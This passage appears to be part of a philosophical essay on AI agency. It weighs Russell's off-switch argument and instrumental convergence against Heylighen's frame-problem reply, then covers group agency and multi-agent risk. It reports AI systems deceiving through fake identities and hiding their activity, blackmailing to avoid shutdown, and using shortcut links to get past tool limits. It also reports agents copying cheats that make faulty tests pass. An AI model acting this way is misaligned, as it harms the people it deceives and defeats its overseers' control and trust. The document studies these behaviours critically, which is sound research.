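A system's task might also give it a motive to resist people. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a well-known version of this argument by Stuart Russell. Suppose a machine has the goal of fetching coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will realise that it will fail if someone switches it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." It therefore has a reason to disable its off-switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

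Staying switched on is an instrumental goal here, meaning a goal that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The travel-booking model could acquire such a goal in the same way. If its owner might end the session before the model has paid for the ticket, keeping the session open helps it get the traveller to Lisbon.

Two ideas turn this into an argument about extreme danger. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could in principle pursue any goal, however trivial. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some goals, such as self-preservation, gaining power and resources, and removing obstacles, help with almost any final goal, so very different systems would tend to pursue them.

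The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the combination with a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis implies that its intelligence wouldn't necessarily make it see that this goal is foolish. Instrumental convergence implies that it would seek control of the world's resources, including the ones we need to live.

### Heylighen's reply from the frame problem

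Heylighen rejects both ideas because of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining every possibility. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves. For a 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible word sequences, and in either case no computer could check them all.

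An intelligent system therefore needs a way to pick out the few options worth considering, and Heylighen argues that values provide it. An unpleasant smell, for example, puts an animal off its food and is also a sign that the food will make it ill. Language models learn from human writing which continuations are plausible. Since people mostly write things that their readers find morally acceptable, Heylighen thinks the plausible continuations will mostly be ethical.

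He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learned human knowledge and human values together. If you asked one to design the most productive paperclip factory, it would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

He also thinks a system devoted to a single goal would run into the frame problem again, because however intelligent it was, it would never finish removing every obstacle to that goal. A system making paperclips would have to plan for floods, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. Its solutions would also interact, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would increase the risk of rust.

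This shows that no system can remove every obstacle, but Russell's argument doesn't require that. The coffee machine has to notice only one obstacle, the person who might switch it off. Heylighen also explains that problem solvers use rules of thumb to avoid impossible searches. A rule such as "find out who can stop you" would serve many goals.

The reply to the orthogonality thesis has a similar weakness. A model can know what is relevant to a goal without approving of the goal. A model that has read about fraud to detect it also knows what a fraudster would need. Heylighen accepts that criminals may ask models for help and that developers must train models to refuse. But a model would need much less of this training if its intelligence gave it good values.

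His argument is more persuasive against the paperclip maximiser itself. A model trained on human writing has learned many competing considerations, and some of them may stop it from taking an extreme step that would help with its task. Instrumental convergence is then at most a tendency, and we need evidence about how often other values override it.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on a test in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the models access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

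In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

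Neither side of the debate had made a forecast for this test, but the results fit well with Heylighen's view that a model's goals come from its task. AISI concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete the challenge. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

Heylighen's view that learned values would filter out unethical steps holds up much less well. He writes that unethical continuations are so improbable that a language model "will simply not make them." Yet Mythos 5 deceived people at length without being told to. Heylighen's own account may help explain this. He thinks a prompt sets up a context that makes some continuations more plausible than others, and deception is a fairly plausible continuation of a story about hacking.

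The argument from instrumental goals fits the deception better. Fake identities are a resource, and a reviewer who might reject the code is an obstacle. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, takes the deception as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals.

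But instrumental convergence alone would lead us to expect this behaviour more often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five. AISI's figures imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. All seven models had an incentive to complete the challenge.

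The enactive account can't explain this difference either, because none of the seven models produces or maintains itself. The models may differ in ability, in how persistently they pursue a task, or in how much their learned values restrain them. Researchers have to study the models themselves to find out which of these matters.

### Did the model think the people were real?

If Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was part of a simulation, it may not have meant to deceive a real person. AISI could not establish when the model understood that its actions had real effects. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this question for AISI by running the model in simulated copies of the original test.

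Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A sincere belief that nobody was real can't easily explain those cases. They found similar problems, usually less pronounced, in models from several developers. The experiments were simulations, so they don't measure how often a model would attack outside a test.

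Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides similar evidence from four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

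Two other findings limit what we can infer from those cases. Anthropic reports that the models never departed from their assigned exercises or tried to hide evidence of what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task, the opposite of what a machine like Russell's would do. Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, first for signs of internet access and then for misconduct, and found no other case as severe.

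Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic, too, judged the AISI incident severe. Newer models have behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected that they were being tested. Heylighen expects training against unethical behaviour to become increasingly reliable, which only the first explanation would support.

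### Goals, imitation or eagerness

Most AI misconduct is less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of cases from October's review. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

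This kind of behaviour has at least three possible explanations, which can overlap. The model may be pursuing a goal, imitating what people write, or going too far to finish a task someone gave it. In the last case, the model is still pursuing a goal, though one that came from outside. Imitation may explain where a goal or tactic came from without explaining why the model persists.

The workarounds look mostly like overeager attempts to complete the assigned task. When a model uses a link-shortening service to open a page, its goal is probably to open the page, and we don't need to assume a further one. This partly explains AISI's incident too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't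 fully explain their behavior.

Imitation seems a better explanation for the sensitive form. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank. This is just what a witness might write in such a form, and it's hard to see how a false tip would help with any larger plan.

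Imitation can also produce something that looks like a survival drive. The Jerusalem Post reports that in simulated office tests from 2025, Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of scenarios, and was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair after reading emails suggesting that the company would shut it down.

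Heylighen gives a similar example, in which a model blackmails its user's boss to stop the user from losing their job. In the Opus 4 test, the model was protecting its own job. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's explanation that the model had learned from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

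If Anthropic's explanation is correct, it supports Heylighen's claim that models absorb values from text, but undermines his confidence about *which* values they absorb. People evolved to compete and dominate, and have written a great deal about both. Heylighen claims that nothing in a model's training would suggest turning people into paperclips, except possibly commentaries on Bostrom's story. Anthropic's explanation suggests that stories about dangerous AI can affect a model's behaviour.

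Anthropic says it has eliminated the blackmail from newer models, which is some evidence that training can correct an obvious moral failure. But other misconduct remains. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Some of them acted against their users' instructions to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Such a model is hard to describe as having no goals except its user's, wherever its preferences came from.

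An experiment like those of Kenton and colleagues could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give a model the same hacking challenge but change it so that deceiving the maintainer no longer helps. A model that deceives only to get the protected data should stop once it learns this, while one that imitates stories about hackers might continue.

### Where the argument fails

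The first three steps of Heylighen's argument are mostly right about organisms and today's language models, except on the difference between real and measured usefulness. Step 4 is also true if a "drive" must come from a system's need to maintain itself. But a learned preference for staying in operation can lead a model to blackmail even if it has nothing to lose.

The argument fails at step 5. A system without a survival drive can still acquire a motive to deceive or resist people, either from its task or from its training text. Heylighen uses the frame problem to rule out the task as a source, but his argument rules out only a plan to deal with every possible obstacle, whereas Mythos 5 concentrated on one reviewer.

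The incidents show that harmful instrumental behaviour doesn't require a living system's drives, contrary to what step 5 assumes. They don't refute the enactive definition of agency, because language models may well fail its three conditions and still be dangerous. Nor do they show that a model would try to exterminate anyone, and a single human reviewer stopped the worst of them.

Step 6 understates the difficulty of a real problem. Heylighen is reassured by evidence that models that reason better also reason better about morality. But in experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people and often attacked anyway. Better moral reasoning won't be enough if the model's conclusions don't affect what it does.

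Heylighen does identify one way AI could develop drives like ours. If agents could copy themselves with variations, natural selection would favour those that spread best, and they might compete with humans for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the ability to copy themselves. The argument from instrumental goals makes this warning more urgent, because an agent might start copying itself just to finish a task.

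### What to study instead

Someone who accepts step 5 has little reason to study how to contain a model that no criminal is misusing. In practice, AISI and Anthropic have responded to the incidents by improving containment. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or tries to escape, blocks the action and alerts a human. These precautions work the same way whether the model has a goal of its own, borrows one from its user or imitates a story.

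Cannon, who works from the enactive account, thinks alignment researchers have misunderstood the alignment problem. They usually treat intelligence as the ability to solve a given task, so if a machine solves the wrong one, they try to specify the task more carefully. Russell proposes building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are, and learn from what people do. Such a machine would ask permission and let people switch it off. Cannon objects that it might act cautiously without ever understanding people better.

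He would rather ask how to make the things that are relevant to humans relevant to AI. His answer is based on the enactive idea that an organism's needs determine what it notices and cares about:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So if AI systems and humans were similar kinds of being, they would have similar values.

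Cannon therefore recommends making AI as similar to humans as possible. It would have a body, live in a physical and social environment, extend its abilities with tools, and have to maintain a precarious existence. He admits that this wouldn't guarantee safety, since humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. Such an AI might also lack some of the advantages of a tireless machine.

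Agents that share values can still have conflicting interests. Two hungry people value the same loaf of bread for the same reason, and may fight over it. Heylighen traces the drive to dominate to this kind of competition, so Cannon's proposal would add the feature whose absence reassures Heylighen. A machine that had to keep itself alive might understand our fear of death better, but it would also have a reason of its own to resist being switched off.

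We can accept Cannon's description of the problem without accepting his solution. When Mythos 5 attacked even though it could predict that people would be harmed, it had the right information but did not treat it as relevant to its choice. Researchers could test whether the model attacks less often when it is asked about harm just before each action. If it does, part of the problem may be what the model attends to, and developers might be able to change that without giving it a body or a life to lose.

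In other enactive research, Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that models, people and institutions continuously shape one another's values, so testing the model alone will miss part of this process. She developed a benchmark that compares a model's answers with the range of answers people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. On attitudes to having homosexual neighbours, for example, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

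The wording of a question can also affect the result. When Johnson asked Google models from 2022 about the importance of family, their answers depended on whether she used words such as "important" or "unimportant". She therefore uses sets of differently worded prompts and compares distributions of answers instead of giving the model a single score.

This method can show whose values a model expresses, but it wouldn't have predicted the behaviour of Mythos 5, which acted against its own statements about harm. It is better suited to the danger that Heylighen sees in sycophancy. A chatbot might agree with an anxious user a little more each day while the user becomes more certain of a delusion. Each answer could look harmless on its own, so researchers would have to follow the same person and chatbot over many conversations to detect this.

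## Agency spread across groups of people and machines

Some philosophers and safety researchers look for agency in groups, networks and human-machine combinations, such as a chatbot and the user whose delusion it encourages. The phrase "distributed agency" covers at least four different claims:

- A group can be an agent in its own right, with views and goals that differ from its members'.
- A person and her tools can together form a single agent.
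- Agency is a status that people give to one another and to things, and no individual has it alone.
- Agents can cause harm by interacting, even if the group they form is not an agent.

The claim about harm doesn't depend on the other three, and much of the worry about networks of AI systems needs nothing more.

### How a group can hold a view that no member holds

Suppose three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the protection would work and each of them could bear the loss. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines that they hold these opinions:

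| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every worker-owner opposes giving up the pay rise, because each of them rejects one of the three reasons for doing so. But each reason has a two-to-one majority in its favour. If the chair takes a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, the company will give up the pay rise even though none of its owners thinks it should.

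Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group that votes by majority can follow its members' opinions on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. Even a committee that never discusses reasons will face this dilemma if it votes on separate issues over several years, because it will eventually reach a question that its earlier decisions have already answered. Pettit argues that groups with a shared purpose are bound to choose consistency, and that a group that does so is a subject with a mind of its own.

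His co-author Christian List defines an intentional agent more generally in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. A group of pedestrians on a street doesn't, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. List thinks group agents are real because we can't explain their behaviour well without treating them as agents, and he gives the same reason in the case of AI systems. Economists, for example, treat firms as profit maximisers, and Cold War scholars treat the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game.

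Members can vote strategically, which makes the voting case less decisive. If worker A sees where the votes are heading, she can say that the danger isn't serious. The claim that it is serious then loses by two to one, and she keeps her pay rise. To predict this, we need to know what A wants, which we would miss if we treated the company as a single mind.

Real courts, where lawyers first noticed the problem, also provide some evidence. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* compares the force that two kinds of reasoning have as precedent: reasoning that a majority of the judges supported, and premises that the court stated but only a minority supported. Equal force would suggest that the court's attitudes differ from its members', but the comparison showed no such gap. A group's view can differ from every member's, but we can't assume that it often does.

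### The objection that only members act

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez denies that groups act at all. As Fourie summarises his view, a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and the corporation only carries out their intentions, though it also helps to shape them. Velasquez later added that a person's intentions literally exist in a conscious mind, while we attribute intentions to a group only in an "as if" sense, because we find the comparison with a person useful or because the law requires it.

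The usual reply is that a group can make a decision that no member intended. None of the three workers, for example, intended to give up the pay rise. Peter French, another philosopher, argued that a corporation's organizational chart and decision-making rules turn the acts of individuals into an act of the corporation. Velasquez could answer that each worker intended to follow the procedure, and that the votes and the rule together explain the outcome.

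Individuals cause everything a company does, just as nerve cells cause every movement of your hand, but we still explain the movement by what you intended. If a company keeps to a policy for 30 years while its entire staff changes, the policy explains the company's behaviour better than a list of who did what. This argument is strongest for long-lived organisations with settled procedures, and weakest for loose, short-lived networks without them.

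The point about consciousness is harder to answer. If language models aren't conscious, a network of them has no members who can act in Velasquez's sense, so its actions would have to originate in the people who built or deployed it, even if they foresaw little of what it would do. Fourie observes that in recent security incidents, nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the test.

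### Tools as parts of a mind, and agency as a social status

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a person and an external object can form a "coupled system" that thinks as a unit. Each part affects the other, and removing the object makes the person less capable. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of facts that most people would remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers think the written address is one of his beliefs, because it does the same job as a memory. Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

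The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim that a calculator someone always carries can be part of how that person thinks.

A language model might meet the same conditions for a user who keeps it at hand and trusts its answers. But Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas a company trains the model and can replace it overnight. If the model is part of the user's mind, the company can alter part of her mind without asking her. This is concerning even if the user and the model don't form a new agent. Otto's notebook extends his memory, but the plan to visit the museum is still his. An agent that combined person and machine would need aims that neither had before the conversation. Such aims may arise when a writer adopts a sentence that the model finished for her.

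In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to others, rather than something to be found inside a person, a tool or the two together. The attribution can change with the observer and the legal setting. Some languages mark it in their grammar. English treats the boy the same way in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", but these languages mark him differently when he acts on something. Anthropologists studying Samoan have used such markers as clues to whom a speaker regards as an agent. Similarly, in an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff, some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not.

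Timaite and Castelle conclude that it makes no sense to say a model has "more" agency than an earlier one. They also warn that such talk can benefit a company, because people who see the model as the agent may blame it instead of the company.

The warning is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, such as which mushrooms are poisonous. Attributing agency helps to explain who gets blamed for an action, but it doesn't predict the action. Mythos 5 would presumably have created the same false identities whether or not anyone called it an agent.

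### An ant colony as a test case

An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and the scent fades when the food runs out. The colony tends to settle on a short route even though no ant compares the possible routes.

An ant colony has a good claim to be a group agent. Its trails represent where food is, and it sends out workers accordingly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies Dennett's test to a similar case, a termite colony. Saying that the colony wants to build a mound predicts a great deal, while saying so of a single termite doesn't help. An ant colony also passes this test, although it does nothing like voting on reasons and checking the results for consistency. Because it rears its own workers and repairs its own nest, it may even come closer than a company to meeting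 the enactive conditions.

The extended mind fits ant colonies less well. A forager may get lost without a trail, so the ant and the trail are a coupled system. But thousands of ants lay and follow the same trail, while in Clark and Chalmers's example only Otto uses his notebook. The trail could count as part of one ant's memory or part of the colony's, and their argument doesn't settle which.

If agency is a social status, an ant colony's agency depends on how people regard it. A biologist may treat the colony as a single forager while a homeowner sees only individual ants, but neither view changes how the ants collect sugar.

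The colony also shows that interactions can cause harm that no one intends. Army ants that lose contact with their column sometimes follow one another's trail in a circle until they die. No ant has this goal, and attributing it to the group wouldn't help us predict anything else the group does. The rule "follow the scent" explains both the deadly circle and the efficient search for food. So even when a group usually behaves like an agent, a particular disaster may not result from its goals.

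### Three accounts of how networks could go wrong

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. Making each agent faithful to its own user doesn't prevent conflict, because the users may want incompatible things.

Most of the causes they discuss, such as private information, errors that spread through a network and feedback loops, don't involve a group agent. The exception is "emergent agency", in which a group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack. For example, one program might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make them. Together the programs could design dangerous chemicals that none could design alone.

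Their example of an emergent goal is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot tries only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together they gradually shift users' political views. This shift could equally be a side effect. The test that Kenton and colleagues used on the mouse would help to show whether it is a goal. If users changed so that the bots' usual choices no longer shifted their views, a group of bots with the goal of shifting them should find another way to do so. If the bots carried on as before, there would be no reason to attribute that goal to them.

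Hammond and colleagues say this part of their account is speculative. It is the only risk for which they give no case study, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. The closest example they found was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that can build large structures without central control.

A second threat model concerns ability more than goals. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. Suppose someone asks for a financial report. One agent divides up the work, another finds company filings, a third extracts the revenue figures and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none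 of them could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect this mainly because of cost. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to the right one. They also argued in December 2025 that single models were too uneven, and that most could not handle software tasks of more than about three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which weakens that argument but not the one about cost.

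A patchwork of agents might become generally capable without anyone noticing. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but nobody releases the network as a whole, and a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make every agent in it more useful. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

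One proposal, which cites List and Pettit's theory of group agency, is that AI agents could form group agents, as people do in corporations. The example given is a set of AI agents that write a financial report together, but this doesn't require group agency. The agents have a new ability as a group, but the goal came from whoever asked for the report.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so most firms have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments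 need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that still rely on people will lose out to those that use AI. People will then have less money to spend and less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. In their milder scenario, people become richer but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the extreme scenario, people can no longer afford land or energy.

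Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem from one to the other. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

The comparison with oil states gives some reason for hope, because Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and it still taxes its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. A society in which most people had lost their incomes might not be stable enough to keep building better AI.

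Kulveit and colleagues' main argument requires only that firms, voters and officials follow their own incentives, so an enactive philosopher who denies that any machine is an agent could accept all of it. They also imagine future states "optimizing for their own persistence", which makes a state sound like a group agent.

### An experiment on cheating among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents learn misconduct from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and preregistered them by writing down the design and predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model once per round, and about 80 per cent of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

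Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, a program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so honest solutions were labelled "rejected" and cheats "accepted". The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

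| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first round, when the teams' records were still empty and agents had nobody to copy, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Vaid calls the first-round cheating spontaneous, but much of it was a response to the instructions.

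The models differed greatly. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

To test how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends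 heavily on the task.

The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence of cause than the team experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Neighbours had other things in common, such as whether the honest agents around them were posting warnings. These warnings helped to reduce cheating, which stood at 12 per cent after three rounds in networks where honest agents pointed out the faulty test, compared with 30 per cent where they did not. In the team experiments, warnings were much less effective once the record had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20 per cent who copied an unlabelled one.

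Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code far more often when it had that label. Or the record may show agents a method that works when every honest solution they can think of fails, which would explain why so many copied cheats marked as rejected. Both probably contribute, and the unlabelled networks show that cheating can spread without any sign of official approval.

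### Was the network an agent?

Vaid's results show that agents influence one another, but not that a team or network had a goal of its own. We can explain each agent's choice by its instructions, the model it ran on and the code it saw. Adding that the network "wanted" to pass the tests wouldn't help us predict anything more.

Vaid didn't test for a result that could have pointed to a group agent. An experimenter could block one way of cheating and see whether agents that had never encountered the block changed their own work so that the team's code still passed. If the team kept doing this as its members changed, attributing a goal to the team would help predict what happened next.

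The shared record doesn't make an agent and its team an extended mind either. Although agents behaved differently without it, as Otto would without his notebook, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't trust the record automatically the way Otto trusts his notebook. It read the record and reported the problem.

The study supports the claim that interaction can cause harm without a group agent. A model that rarely cheated alone cheated almost every time it saw an accepted cheat, even though its weights and the rule against cheating were the same. An evaluator who tested it only in isolation would have judged it fairly trustworthy.

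### Research on groups and institutions

Vaid recommends that evaluators let models see the graded work of other agents. For example, they could test the travel-booking model among copies that can see one another's purchases and how customers rated them. Developers could also withhold the "accepted" label until code has passed hidden tests, and make sure warnings arrive before then. Nobody yet knows whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop agents from copying it.

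Researchers who worry about group agents need ways to detect a group's goals. Hammond and colleagues suggest extending causal methods such as those of Kenton and colleagues to "causal games", which model several decision-makers at once. They warn that tools that inspect a single model may miss a goal that only the group has. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adapts Kenton and colleagues' definition to grade a system by how it chooses actions, how well it represents their effects and how it adapts when those effects change. A group of simple agents could then score higher than any of its members, because its members can act, observe the results and share what they learn.

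Timaite and Castelle think researchers should study how people come to treat a system as an agent, and who escapes blame when they do. They favour "social licensing", in which regulators would decide when a system may be treated as an agent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping networks of agents inside controlled markets, separate from the open internet and the real financial system. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their outputs before these had real-world effects. The market's rules are the first of four layers of defence; the others are safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call for proposals with four other funders, lists this work and that of Hammond and colleagues among its inspirations.

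Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people still have. They would track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how much of the most popular culture comes from people. Their long-term aim is "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and machines responsive to human values. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

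Their argument also raises a problem for Tomašev and colleagues' controlled markets, which rely on prices and reputations to reward agents for useful work. In these markets, the paying customers determine what counts as useful. If most of them were other AI agents, an agent could follow all the market's rules and still be rewarded for work that no person wanted.

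## Agency as separable properties, some of which can be left out

Some accounts treat agency as a profile of several properties (Chai and Railton list seven) rather than a single defining feature. If a system needs a particular property to be dangerous, a developer could try to build a capable system without it.

### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

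- *Goal-directedness.* A system has a minimal degree of this if, in Dennett's sense, it aims for certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. At a high level, the system represents how valuable each outcome is and what each action would lead to, and chooses by combining the two.
- *Autonomy.* A minimally autonomous system starts acting without a prompt. A highly autonomous one also learns about the world and develops goals that its designer didn't give it.
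- *Efficacy.* This is the degree to which a system changes the world itself, without a person acting on its suggestions.
- *Planning.* A system that plans makes decisions that depend on one another over time. It must have learned that some outcomes are useful because of what they lead to later.
- *Intentionality*, or acting for reasons. This requires beliefs that the system can revise in the light of evidence, and an ability to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

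Psychologists already test animals for high-level goal-directedness. In one test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes that food unpleasant. If the rat presses less the next time it sees the lever, it represents what the lever is for, but if it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit.

The list includes properties from accounts that usually compete. Goal-directedness comes from Dennett, and intentionality is close to the standard theory. Dung treats only minimal goal-directedness as necessary for agency. A robot that moves at random might start moving on its own and knock over a vase, but it isn't an agent because its movements serve no purpose.

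Dung discusses chess engines and ChatGPT himself. If we apply his definitions to four systems, the results are roughly as follows:

| | Thermostat | Chess program that learned by playing | Chat assistant without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | High | Minimal | Minimal or higher |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Minimal | None | Some |
| Efficacy | High | Low | None | Low |
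| Planning | None | Some | Some | More |
| Acting for reasons | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Dung's scale for efficacy measures how directly a system acts, not how much it can change. A thermostat scores well because it heats a real room without help, while a coding agent scores low because it acts in a virtual environment, usually under supervision. This ranking seems wrong as a guide to danger, since a coding agent could delete a hospital's records.

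The planning scores also depend on a disputable choice about what counts as planning. Dung wouldn't credit an old chess program with planning if its programmers had supplied all its information about useful moves, even if it looked many moves ahead. An opponent might not notice any difference between that program and one that had learned the information itself.

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent therefore has more agency than the chat assistant. The thermostat and the chat assistant cannot be ranked against each other, because the thermostat is more autonomous and the assistant plans better.

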